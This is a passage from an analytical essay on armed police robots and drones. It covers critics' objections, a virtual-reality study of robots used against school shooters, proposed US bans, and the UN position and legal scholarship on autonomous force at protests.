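Other critics worry more about the operator's state of mind. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, argued that police will inevitably overuse force that carries no risk for them. Stanley (2022) added in *It's Simply Too Dangerous to Arm Robots* that remote force will more often hit the wrong people, and that a poor signal or a hacker could interfere with the controls. EFF argued for a complete ban, saying that an officer looking at a laptop miles away knows less about what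 is happening and may feel less empathy for the person on the screen.

EFF also expects police to use the equipment for more and more purposes. It cites the cell-site simulator, a device that locates mobile phones, which was developed for foreign battlefields and eventually used by American police to catch a man who had stolen $57 worth of food. This shows how far a tool's use can move from its original purpose, but a phone tracker is invisible and physically harmless, whereas people notice when a robot injures someone. American police have not regularly killed with robots since Dallas, although the backlash in San Francisco and Oakland may be part of the reason.

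Both sides could be right, since distance may prevent some shootings by frightened officers and also lead to more spraying by officers who find it convenient. The second effect probably matters more at protests, where police use much of their force to move people who threaten nobody. Enemark adds that people who cannot see or reach the officers hurting them may become angrier, so a tactic meant to restore order could make the violence worse.

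### Drones against school shooters

The strongest argument for armed robots is that they could stop a killer before the police arrive. CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* reported in July 2026 that schools in Colorado, Florida and Georgia would start the academic year with drones from Mithril Defense. The drones carry pepper spray and strobe lights and can fly down a corridor at up to 50 miles an hour.

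Pilots at the company's headquarters in Austin, Texas, fly the drones remotely, so a private employee hundreds of miles away may be the one who sprays somebody in a Florida school. A company pilot who does nothing else may fly better than a local officer who trains twice a year. But the pilot does not know the pupils or the building as a teacher would, and may not recognise the caretaker running towards the noise with a fire extinguisher.

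In June 2026, EFF was sceptical that school drones would work. The demonstrations it had seen online mostly showed drones crashing into motionless dummies in tidy surroundings. A real gunman might shoot at the drone and hit the children running away behind it.

*Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025) provides the best available numbers. Its participants were 150 male volunteers from a university, with an average age of 23.5. Each wore a headset and spent five minutes trying to shoot as many characters as possible in a virtual copy of Columbine High School in Colorado, the scene of a real massacre. In most groups, two ground robots, one on each floor, tried to get in the way.

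These robots were autonomous. Software predicted where the shooter would be in five seconds, and an "aggressive" robot raced there. A "passive" one followed five metres behind him. Some robots only moved, some also used a siren and flashing lights, and some used those and released puffs of smoke. Thirty people took part in each condition.

| What the shooter faced | Average number of victims |
|---|---|
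| No robot | 35.2 |
| Aggressive robot, no other distraction | 32.1 |
| Aggressive robot, siren and lights | 29.2 |
| Passive robot, siren, lights and smoke | 24.8 |
| Aggressive robot, siren, lights and smoke | 18.8 |

The last robot reduced the number of victims by 46.6 per cent. Most of that reduction seems to have come from smoke. Adding smoke to an aggressive robot with a siren and lights cut the number of victims by about a third, a difference that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Adding only the siren and lights made no clear difference, and neither did changing the approach from passive to aggressive when the robot already had smoke. Across all the robots, the reduction was 25.5 per cent, which just missed significance after the correction (*p* = 0.057).

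The volunteers were not killers, although McClurg cites earlier work in which people playing this role resembled real school shooters in firing rate and accuracy. The paper also describes the no-robot group as coming from an earlier study, so some of the difference could have other causes. The robots had an easy task because their sensors never failed, cameras gave them the shooter's exact location, and nobody had time to learn how to avoid them. The experiment did not measure whether smoke would also stop pupils from finding the exit.

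### From a school corridor to a march

A gunman can also attack a protest, as one did in Dallas. As with a gunman in a school, the argument for using force against him is that he is killing people, and it does not depend on the protest. Stopping him protects the marchers' lives and their right to assemble.

The school simulation does not justify using the same machine on the marchers. In the simulation, the shooter had already been identified and was shooting people, which met most of the test for using force before the robot moved. At a march, the police would have to establish such facts themselves. A robot that can distract a known gunman very well may still be bad at identifying which of 300 people is about to throw a bottle.

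The effects on bystanders also differ. Smoke may not reach pupils hiding in locked classrooms, but people packed into a street may lose sight of the exits and of each other. Noise can be just as dangerous. Isaacs and colleagues describe a drone attachment from a company that Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns, has acquired. It fires five bursts of sound at 165 decibels, compared with about 140 for a handgun. The noise might confuse a killer in a corridor for a second, but thousands of people in a crowd might mistake it for gunfire and run.

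Some suppliers have promoted armed drones without citing school shootings. In 2014, the South African company Desert Wolf launched a drone called the Skunk and offered it to mining companies as a way to deal with strikers. Its four barrels can fire solid plastic balls or pepper balls. Enemark reports that police in the Indian city of Lucknow bought five the following year. A senior officer there said the drones could shower pepper powder on "an unruly mob".

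A city could adopt a fairly clear rule that allows armed drones only against someone who is shooting people. But police would then have the drones and trained pilots on the day of a difficult march, and a single vote could widen the rule.

### Bans, exceptions and conditions

EFF and the ACLU oppose armed police robots even in a standoff like the one in Dallas. EFF would ban weapons on any police robot or drone, whether remote-controlled or autonomous, lethal or less lethal. The ACLU's Stanley would also bar unarmed robots from pushing, nudging or pressing against people. Both would still allow bomb disposal.

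A complete ban is easy to understand and check, since anyone can see whether a robot is armed. It would also have prevented the Dallas killing. If that killing was necessary, a ban could lead to deaths in a similar case. Such cases seem rare, however, and at most protests the police would lose little, because they already have tear gas, shields and officers who can make arrests.

New York City's council has considered bans more than once. Wood's *A New York City Councilmember has proposed the first bill* describes a fifteen-line proposal from 2021 to stop the city's police from using, or threatening to use, a robot armed with any weapon. In 2026 another council member, Jennifer Gutierrez, planned a similar bill, which suggests that the first one never became law. CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots* reports that her bill would not apply to drones.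 The city's police already have an internal policy against arming robots, which they could change themselves.

Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics* describes a bill, H.5444, that would forbid people to make, sell or use armed robots, or to use robots to threaten or physically restrain anyone. Police could still use robots for bomb disposal and in emergencies involving imminent threats, and would have to report on their use. The reporting would help, but the word "imminent" raises the same problem as in San Francisco, because a man about to throw a bottle is also an imminent threat. Legislators could limit the emergency exception to threats to life and state whether it applies at an assembly.

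*Police Robots*, by the Policing Project at New York University's law school, proposed a moratorium instead of a permanent ban. The moratorium would stop police from using ground robots or drones to injure or physically threaten anyone, and it could last until a task force had studied the machines' safety, public opinion and the rules they would need. The group wanted to wait because American police are already hard to hold responsible for wrongdoing and researchers know too little about how armed robots affect people.

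For other uses, the Policing Project set conditions. Human operators would decide where a robot goes and how it deals with people, and the robot would log their commands. Police would announce in advance where patrol robots would be, partly because a robot at a protest might keep people away. Independent testers would check physical safety, and suppliers would have to provide data to support any claim in their advertising. That data would help buyers of the Nexwise dog, who need to know how often it makes mistakes. Suppliers would also need a way to disable robots that police were misusing, though a hacker might be able to use it too.

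These proposals would treat the same machine differently.

| Proposal | Bomb robot, as in Dallas | Drone with pepper spray over a march | Unarmed ground robot blocking people's way |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's ban | Forbidden | Not covered | Not covered |
| New York City bill, 2026 | Forbidden | Not covered | Allowed unless likely to injure |
| Massachusetts bill | Possible in an emergency | Possible in an emergency | Forbidden if it restrains people, with exceptions |
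| Stanley | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden if it pushes or constrains people |
| Policing Project | Forbidden for now | Forbidden for now | Forbidden except for rescue or to keep people from a hazard |

The rules in the last column affect the remote-controlled barrier that could protect a speaker from a hostile crowd. Under the Policing Project's rule, police could use the barrier only if the crowd counted as a hazard to the speaker, or if she counted as a hazard to herself. It would be worth adding an exception for separating two groups, provided an officer controls the barrier and everyone has a clear way out.

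State laws on armed police drones and robots still vary. North Dakota became the first state to allow police drones with less-lethal weapons. According to the ACLU of Massachusetts, its bill started as a complete ban until a lobbyist got the wording changed. Enemark reports that several other states had expressly prohibited armed drones by then, and that in 2017 a Connecticut committee defeated a bill to let police use deadly drones. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* describes a proposal in Montana that would bind the police as well as the public. California's AB 481 requires police to disclose their equipment and seek approval, but each city decides what to approve.

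Where there is no law, a supplier's policy may be the only limit. Boston Dynamics, which makes the robot dog Spot, forbids customers to arm its robots. Ghost Robotics has built a robot dog with a rifle to sell to the military. Adam Bry, who runs the police drone supplier Skydio, said in 2026 that it was misguided for people in a Silicon Valley office to ban customers from particular uses. He was answering a question about the military, but EFF took his answer as a warning about the police too.

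EFF therefore wants legislators to act before police buy the machines. In June 2026 it called for laws that cover both drones and robots, forbid less-lethal as well as deadly force, and stop cities and states from buying armed models. On 30 November, after United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in war, Guariglia (2026) wrote for EFF in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that many Americans were discovering that no law protected them from armed police drones and robots. His claim is too broad, because some states have banned armed drones, but those bans may not stop police from putting pepper spray on a legged robot.

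## The United Nations position on autonomous force at assemblies

American rules on armed robots often cover only deadly force, and the main United Nations statement on autonomous weapons at protests appears to do the same. The UN Human Rights Committee's 2020 general comment on peaceful assembly says police must never use fully autonomous weapons systems during an assembly. It describes these as systems "where lethal force can be used against assembly participants without meaningful human intervention".

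Christof Heyns, the former UN expert on unlawful killing, had joined the UN Human Rights Committee by then and led the drafting as rapporteur. According to the Committee's minutes, one member wanted the ban to read "shall never be used" instead of "should never be used". The published version uses "must never". Heyns raised the problem of who should be held responsible for a robot's mistaken decision.

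### What the ban covers

The phrase about lethal force might explain why the Committee objected to autonomous weapons in general, or it might limit the ban to weapons that can kill. The second reading fits the grammar better.

Heyns had used broader wording in a 2016 report with Maina Kiai, then the UN's expert on freedom of assembly. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) quotes Heyns and Kiai's recommendation that states prohibit autonomous weapons "that require no meaningful human control", which was not limited to lethal weapons. They also wanted officers to "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force". The Committee's sentence is firmer but seems to cover fewer weapons.

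Even on the narrow reading, the ban depends on what a machine *can* do, so police could not avoid it by switching a robot to a gentler setting. For machines that act without an officer's decision, the ban would probably apply as follows.

| Machine | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Robot with a gun | Yes |
| Robot with a gun and a net, set to use only the net | Probably, because it can still use lethal force |
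| Drone that drops tear gas shells | Arguably, because a shell or the gas can kill |
| Robot dog that fires a net or a stun device | Probably not, unless a small risk of death is enough |
| Robot that only films and gives warnings | No |

Tear gas is a hard case because courts have not clearly separated lethal from less-lethal force. *Defending the Boundary* (Brehm, 2017), a study for the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights, cites a Turkish case about tear gas grenades that killed a demonstrator. The European Court of Human Rights called their use "lethal force" and "potentially lethal force" in the same paragraph. Brehm argues that a weapon's effects depend on how people use it and who gets hit, as well as on its design. But if any risk of death made force lethal, the word would exclude almost nothing, and the ban would cover even a robot that shoves people,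 since a shove can kill someone who hits his head on a kerb.

A police force could therefore argue that the ban leaves it free to use an autonomous net, though it would still have to pass the force test each time the net fired. The difference would matter most in court, where a protester challenging a robot with a gun would only need to show that the robot was autonomous, while one caught in a net would have to argue about whether the net was necessary, probably using records held by the police.

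### How much the ban binds

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights binds the states that have ratified it, but the Committee's comments on it have a weaker status. *HR Committee*, a statement by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, calls the 2020 comment an authoritative interpretation of the right of assembly. Saxon's doctoral thesis at Leiden University, *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (2016), classes such comments as soft law. A court can rely on the comment, but a government does not break the treaty merely by disagreeing with the Committee's interpretation. China, where a company sells the net-firing dog and police researchers have described riot control without officers, has signed the Covenant but not ratified it.

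The UN's 2020 guidance on less-lethal weapons and its 2024 model protocol on policing protests are advice to governments and police forces, and no state has to adopt them. They may still matter for nets and gas, because a court deciding whether police used a weapon properly may consult official guidance.

The Committee was less strict about autonomous weapons outside protests. In its 2019 comment on the right to life, it recommended that states not develop or operate them, in war or peace, unless it is established that their use conforms with that right. A manufacturer could try to meet that condition with good test results. The sentence on assemblies contains no such exception, so it rules out even an autonomous weapon that passed every test.

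### Marches without notice and isolated violence

The UN Human Rights Committee's other rules on assemblies also limit what police could program a machine to do, even one that cannot kill. Many countries require organisers to notify the authorities before a march. The Committee accepts such requirements within limits, but holds that failing to give notice does not make taking part unlawful and is not in itself a reason to disperse the assembly or arrest people. It is more critical of systems that require permission. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, in its page *General Comment No. 37* and a related page, considers having to ask for authorisation contrary to the idea that assembly is a basic right.

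The drone in the Volgograd patent, which would respond to a rally for being unauthorised, conflicts with these rules.

The Committee's rule that isolated violence does not make a whole assembly violent would also forbid setting a robot to switch from watching to dispersing once it counts a set number of thrown objects. Opponents may have thrown some of those objects, and violence against a march does not make the march violent. Human Rights Watch notes that marchers may carry gas masks, helmets or mock weapons as part of their message, or cover their faces to protect their privacy. A detector trained to find people prepared for a fight could easily flag these marchers.

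### Why Heyns thought policing was the harder case

Heyns argued in 2016 that autonomous weapons are harder to justify in policing than in war, mainly because police have a duty to protect the public. The law of war allows soldiers to kill enemy fighters and tolerates some deaths among bystanders. Debates about military robots are therefore often about whether the machines would wrongly kill fewer people than soldiers do. But a police force cannot justify shooting a peaceful marcher by showing that wrongful deaths are low overall, and even a violent person keeps the right to life.

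He also objected to the timing of the decision. Police may use deadly force only in an emergency that leaves them no other choice. Brehm quotes his point that the rules for when an algorithm releases force are set in advance, "on the basis of hypotheticals", when there is no pressing emergency. Police orders are also written in advance, but an officer who receives one still has to decide whether it was meant for the situation in front of her.

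Heyns did allow for a narrow use of automation. If a hostage-taker were exposed too briefly for a police sniper to react, a system programmed to recognise his face could fire in time. Brehm leaves open whether this would be lawful, and describes a system that works within very tight limits of time and place under constant human supervision. In the hostage case, officers have already identified one man and decided that they may shoot him, so the system determines only when to fire, whereas at a march it would also have to select the target.

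On practical grounds, he questioned whether machines could judge the permissible level of force, given their limited ability to interpret human intentions and "the subtleties of human behaviour". Human Rights Watch adds that tone of voice and facial expression help officers tell a threat from a joke or a panic attack. It also says that people may behave differently in front of a machine. Someone who does not know what he is supposed to do may freeze or back away with his hands raised, and the robot could classify his fear as hostility.

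Human Rights Watch also argues that a machine cannot calm people down. Officers can talk to organisers, appeal to an angry man's interests or let him save face.

### If the machine never made a mistake

Suppose a robot always identified the right person, correctly predicted whether he was about to throw a bottle, and could determine the mildest measure that would stop him. This would remove the worry about misreading people and much of the worry about biased errors, such as those in three commercial systems that Human Rights Watch cites. All three systems misjudged the gender of light-skinned men at most 0.8 per cent of the time, but two misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women more than 34 per cent of the time.

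The claim that machines cannot calm people would still partly hold, because seeing a situation accurately is different from persuading anyone. But it is a fairly risky prediction about technology now that software can hold long conversations, although talking to one willing user is very different from calming a frightened crowd. Police could also let a human negotiator speak through the robot's loudspeaker, which would solve the problem without making the robot autonomous.

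Accuracy is also limited as a standard because it applies to facts, such as whether a man is holding a bottle, but not in the same way to judgments, such as whether clearing a road is worth bruising him. Two panels of European judges disagreed about the Lithuanian roadblocks on the same facts. If a supplier claimed that its robot was perfectly accurate on proportionality, that would mean only that the robot agreed with whoever had marked the test.

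In a 2013 report on war, Heyns also argued that a person has to make the decision to use lethal force and "internalize" the loss of each life. Responsibility for mistakes would matter less if machines made none, but even then they could not take responsibility in this sense.

Heyns's argument from dignity does not depend on machines making mistakes either. He objected to people becoming casualties of calculations by an "unthinking entity", which reduces them to the ones and zeros of its code. Human Rights Watch says explicitly that its own concern about dignity would remain even if autonomous weapons made no errors. It argues that a machine cannot understand the value of a life, has no compassion to restrain it, and treats its target as a set of data points.

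This argument is strongest against machines that kill. It is somewhat weaker against machines that use nets, because much of it concerns what death means to beings who will die. It also depends on comparing machines with people at their best. An officer who beats a marcher in a rage shows him no more respect than a robot would, and the marcher might well prefer a robot that never erred. Human Rights Watch replies that people can respect others' dignity and machines never can. That is a reason to want better officers, but it does little to help a marcher facing a bad one.

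The better argument, at least for less-lethal force, is about who decides whether to use force on a particular person. A perfectly accurate robot would examine the man with the bottle individually. But the law mostly permits force rather than requiring it, so an officer can decide not to use force that would be lawful. She might see that the man is crying, recognise him as the father of someone the police have just hurt, and give him another minute. Engineers could program a delay for people who cry, but they would have to think of it beforehand. In a 2014 talk that Saxon cites, Heyns linked dignity with the hope that somebody may show compassion or have a last-minute change of mind. Only a person at the scene or at the controls could fulfil that hope, however accurate the robot became.

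### The duty to decide case by case

Brehm reaches a similar conclusion from court decisions, relying less on the idea of dignity. She describes a duty to "individuate" force, which means justifying each use of force by the circumstances of the person it affects.

Some of the cases concern the East German border, where the authorities laid mines, installed automatic-fire devices and ordered guards to protect it "at all costs". The European Court of Human Rights objected to the weapons' indiscriminate effects and to the categorical orders. The state had marked the forbidden zones clearly and told people about them, but this did not make the killings lawful.

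A Turkish case decided in 2006 concerned a boy who followed his sheep into a minefield around a security post and lost his leg. The minefield was fenced and marked with warning signs, and the authorities had told the nearby village about it. The Court accepted that the mines were meant to protect the post, but found these precautions clearly insufficient because the field lay on the village's grazing land. In cases from the buffer zone in Cyprus, it also held that the absolute necessity of lethal force still had to be assessed even when a person ignored a warning, appeared to carry a weapon or wore an enemy uniform.

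Those rulings would make it hard to legally justify a robot that used force on anyone who stayed in a square after a deadline. Staying resembles ignoring a warning, and some of those who remain may be trapped, as at Chandigarh. Brehm concludes that, outside combat, people must be "continuously and actively (personally) engaged" in every use of force. She also applies this to weapons sold as non-lethal, because the same device can briefly stop one person, unlawfully detain another and badly injure a third.

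Her conclusion goes somewhat further than the cases. Unlike a mine, a good enough robot might be able to tell a shepherd from a soldier. The Court has not ruled on a machine that assesses each person before acting, and it could decide that such an assessment is enough. But the cases show that fences, warnings and a legitimate purpose cannot replace an assessment of the individual.

In a less dramatic case, officials at an airport in Azerbaijan held a passenger because of a database error. A human official's intervention allowed them to correct the mistake in time. An automatic gate using the same database would have had no basis for detecting the error.

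### Staying away from the march

Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons could also weaken the right of assembly without using any force, because people may stay at home if they believe a government has them. It cites the philosopher Peter Asaro, who compares this to how fear of soldiers can keep people off the streets even when the soldiers never shoot. The machines would also need cameras and data to select targets, and some people avoid demonstrations where police might record them.

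Human Rights Watch helped found Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of 270 organisations for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's claim that such weapons would deter people from protesting is a prediction rather than a measurement of how many have stayed away. The prediction is plausible, because demonstrators filmed at Shambhu were threatened with losing their passports.

Accuracy might not reduce the fear, because a robot is accurate only relative to its instructions, which a government chooses. If the government tells it to stop everyone who insults the president, a robot that never misses is worse for free speech than one that often misses. Protesters who trust the instructions may feel safer with an accurate robot, but their protests are probably not the ones that most need protection.

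### The case for autonomous systems

Saxon makes a better case for autonomous police robots than most of their critics acknowledge. He accepts that the technology of 2016 could not make the judgements that human rights law requires, but expects that later systems might. He argues that human rights law should require police to use such a system if it would reduce the need for lethal force.

His main reason is that a machine need not fire to save itself. When a suspect threatens only the robot, killing the suspect is not absolutely necessary, so the robot's presence should rule out lethal force unless someone else nearby is in danger. This turns the point that machines have no fear into a good legal rule, but the rule applies equally to remote-controlled robots.

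Saxon also imagines a commander whose only available officers have a history of abusing people. A machine might then be the safer choice if someone outside the force wrote its settings and controlled when it was deployed, because a force that tolerates abusive officers is unlikely to be careful about the instructions it gives its robots.

Despite these arguments, Saxon concludes that regular use of autonomous weapons for complex decisions about force would violate human dignity. His reason, unlike Heyns's, is that officers would lose practice in moral and legal reasoning, and society would stop developing that ability. He treats this as a breach of their freedom of thought, which governments may not suspend even in an emergency.

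As a legal claim, this seems overstretched. Police orders already take many decisions away from officers without stopping them from thinking, and Saxon himself accepts autopilots. He answers that flying at a set altitude takes little moral judgement, which is true, but it does not show that an officer has a *right* to make the harder decisions. He also defends putting dignity before life by pointing to countries that permit assisted dying. But there the person who chooses dignity is the one who will die, whereas with police robots he would be asking a bystander to accept more danger so that officers could keep exercising their judgement.

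The practical worry behind his argument is sounder. Officers who rarely make decisions about force may become bad at making them, and would then be poor supervisors when the machine failed.

Saxon proposes "co-active design", in which people and machines depend on each other and work as a team. Software might track a crowd and flag where a fight may be starting, while an officer decides whether anyone should use force. He argues that full autonomy offers police little because its chief advantage is speed, and under the law they should escalate gradually and use force only as a last resort. This is convincing for a sit-down protest, where a few seconds' delay does no harm, but less so when a man is raising a knife.

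Co-active design would comply with the Committee's ban if the officer really made the decision. To ensure that, legislators would have to specify what she must know and how much time she must have to decide. Saxon wants them to debate the design openly and write it into law.

In *Human rights implications of autonomous weapon systems in domestic law enforcement* (2017), the international lawyer Andrea Spagnolo assumes that states will not adopt a general ban and asks what duties they would then have. He doubts that the machines could assess necessity and proportionality. The duties he describes increase with the machine's independence. A person supervising a robot must stop it if she knows, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to somebody's life. If nobody supervises it, the state must constantly monitor whether it works properly. After a death, the state must investigate independently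 and promptly.

Those duties would be worth having even alongside a ban on lethal machines, because other machines would remain in use. But monitoring whether a robot works properly cannot replace supervising it at the moment it acts. Monitoring may reveal a fault in how the robot responds to crutches only after it has fired a net at someone using them and injured that person. To prevent the injury, somebody would have to notice the mistake before the net fired.

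Spagnolo also argues that a machine that protected life more carefully would intrude more on privacy. To avoid wrongly killing someone, it should know as much as possible about the scene, which would require screening people and places beforehand. For example, a robot might need to know who everyone in the square was to reliably tell a grieving father from an attacker.

Another argument for machines is that they can record what their sensors detected and when they fired, while an officer may forget or lie. Brehm accepts that modern systems produce a lot of data, and argues that states using them should therefore meet higher expectations. But her own example shows that a state can record an operation and still withhold basic facts about it. Control centres reportedly recorded video of the whole area covered by Israel's remote-controlled guns along the Gaza fence, yet the army refused to disclose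 how many Palestinians the system had killed.

Even a published record may not explain much. Spagnolo asks whether a victim's relatives could accept an explanation made of probabilities and algorithms, and quotes an expert who told a British parliamentary inquiry that some algorithms are "too complex to describe in clear English". A log could still show that a robot fired at 3.14 pm at a man holding a phone. That would help his family prove what happened, but they would also want somebody to explain why the robot fired and take responsibility for it.

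### Talks about a treaty

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons in war. As Brehm explains, the talks formally concerned lethal autonomous weapons as a means of warfare. Most police robots fall outside that subject because they would operate in peacetime and carry gas, nets or stun devices. States at the talks have mentioned human rights law but have concentrated on the law of war.

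By 2025, according to Human Rights Watch, at least 129 countries supported negotiating a binding treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. That is a majority of the world's states, but the convention's members decide by consensus, so a few opponents can block an agreement. Human Rights Watch wants the treaty negotiated in a forum where states can vote. The convention's November 2026 meeting in Geneva also requires consensus, and an agreement reached there would not automatically apply to police at a protest.

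Human Rights Watch has proposed a treaty that would require meaningful human control over any "use of force", a phrase chosen to include policing as well as war. It would prohibit autonomous weapons, lethal or not, that operate without such control or that target people. Both prohibitions would apply to the Nexwise dog if it fires its net without an officer's command. They would not cover the drone at Chandigarh, because a person decided when to release the gas.
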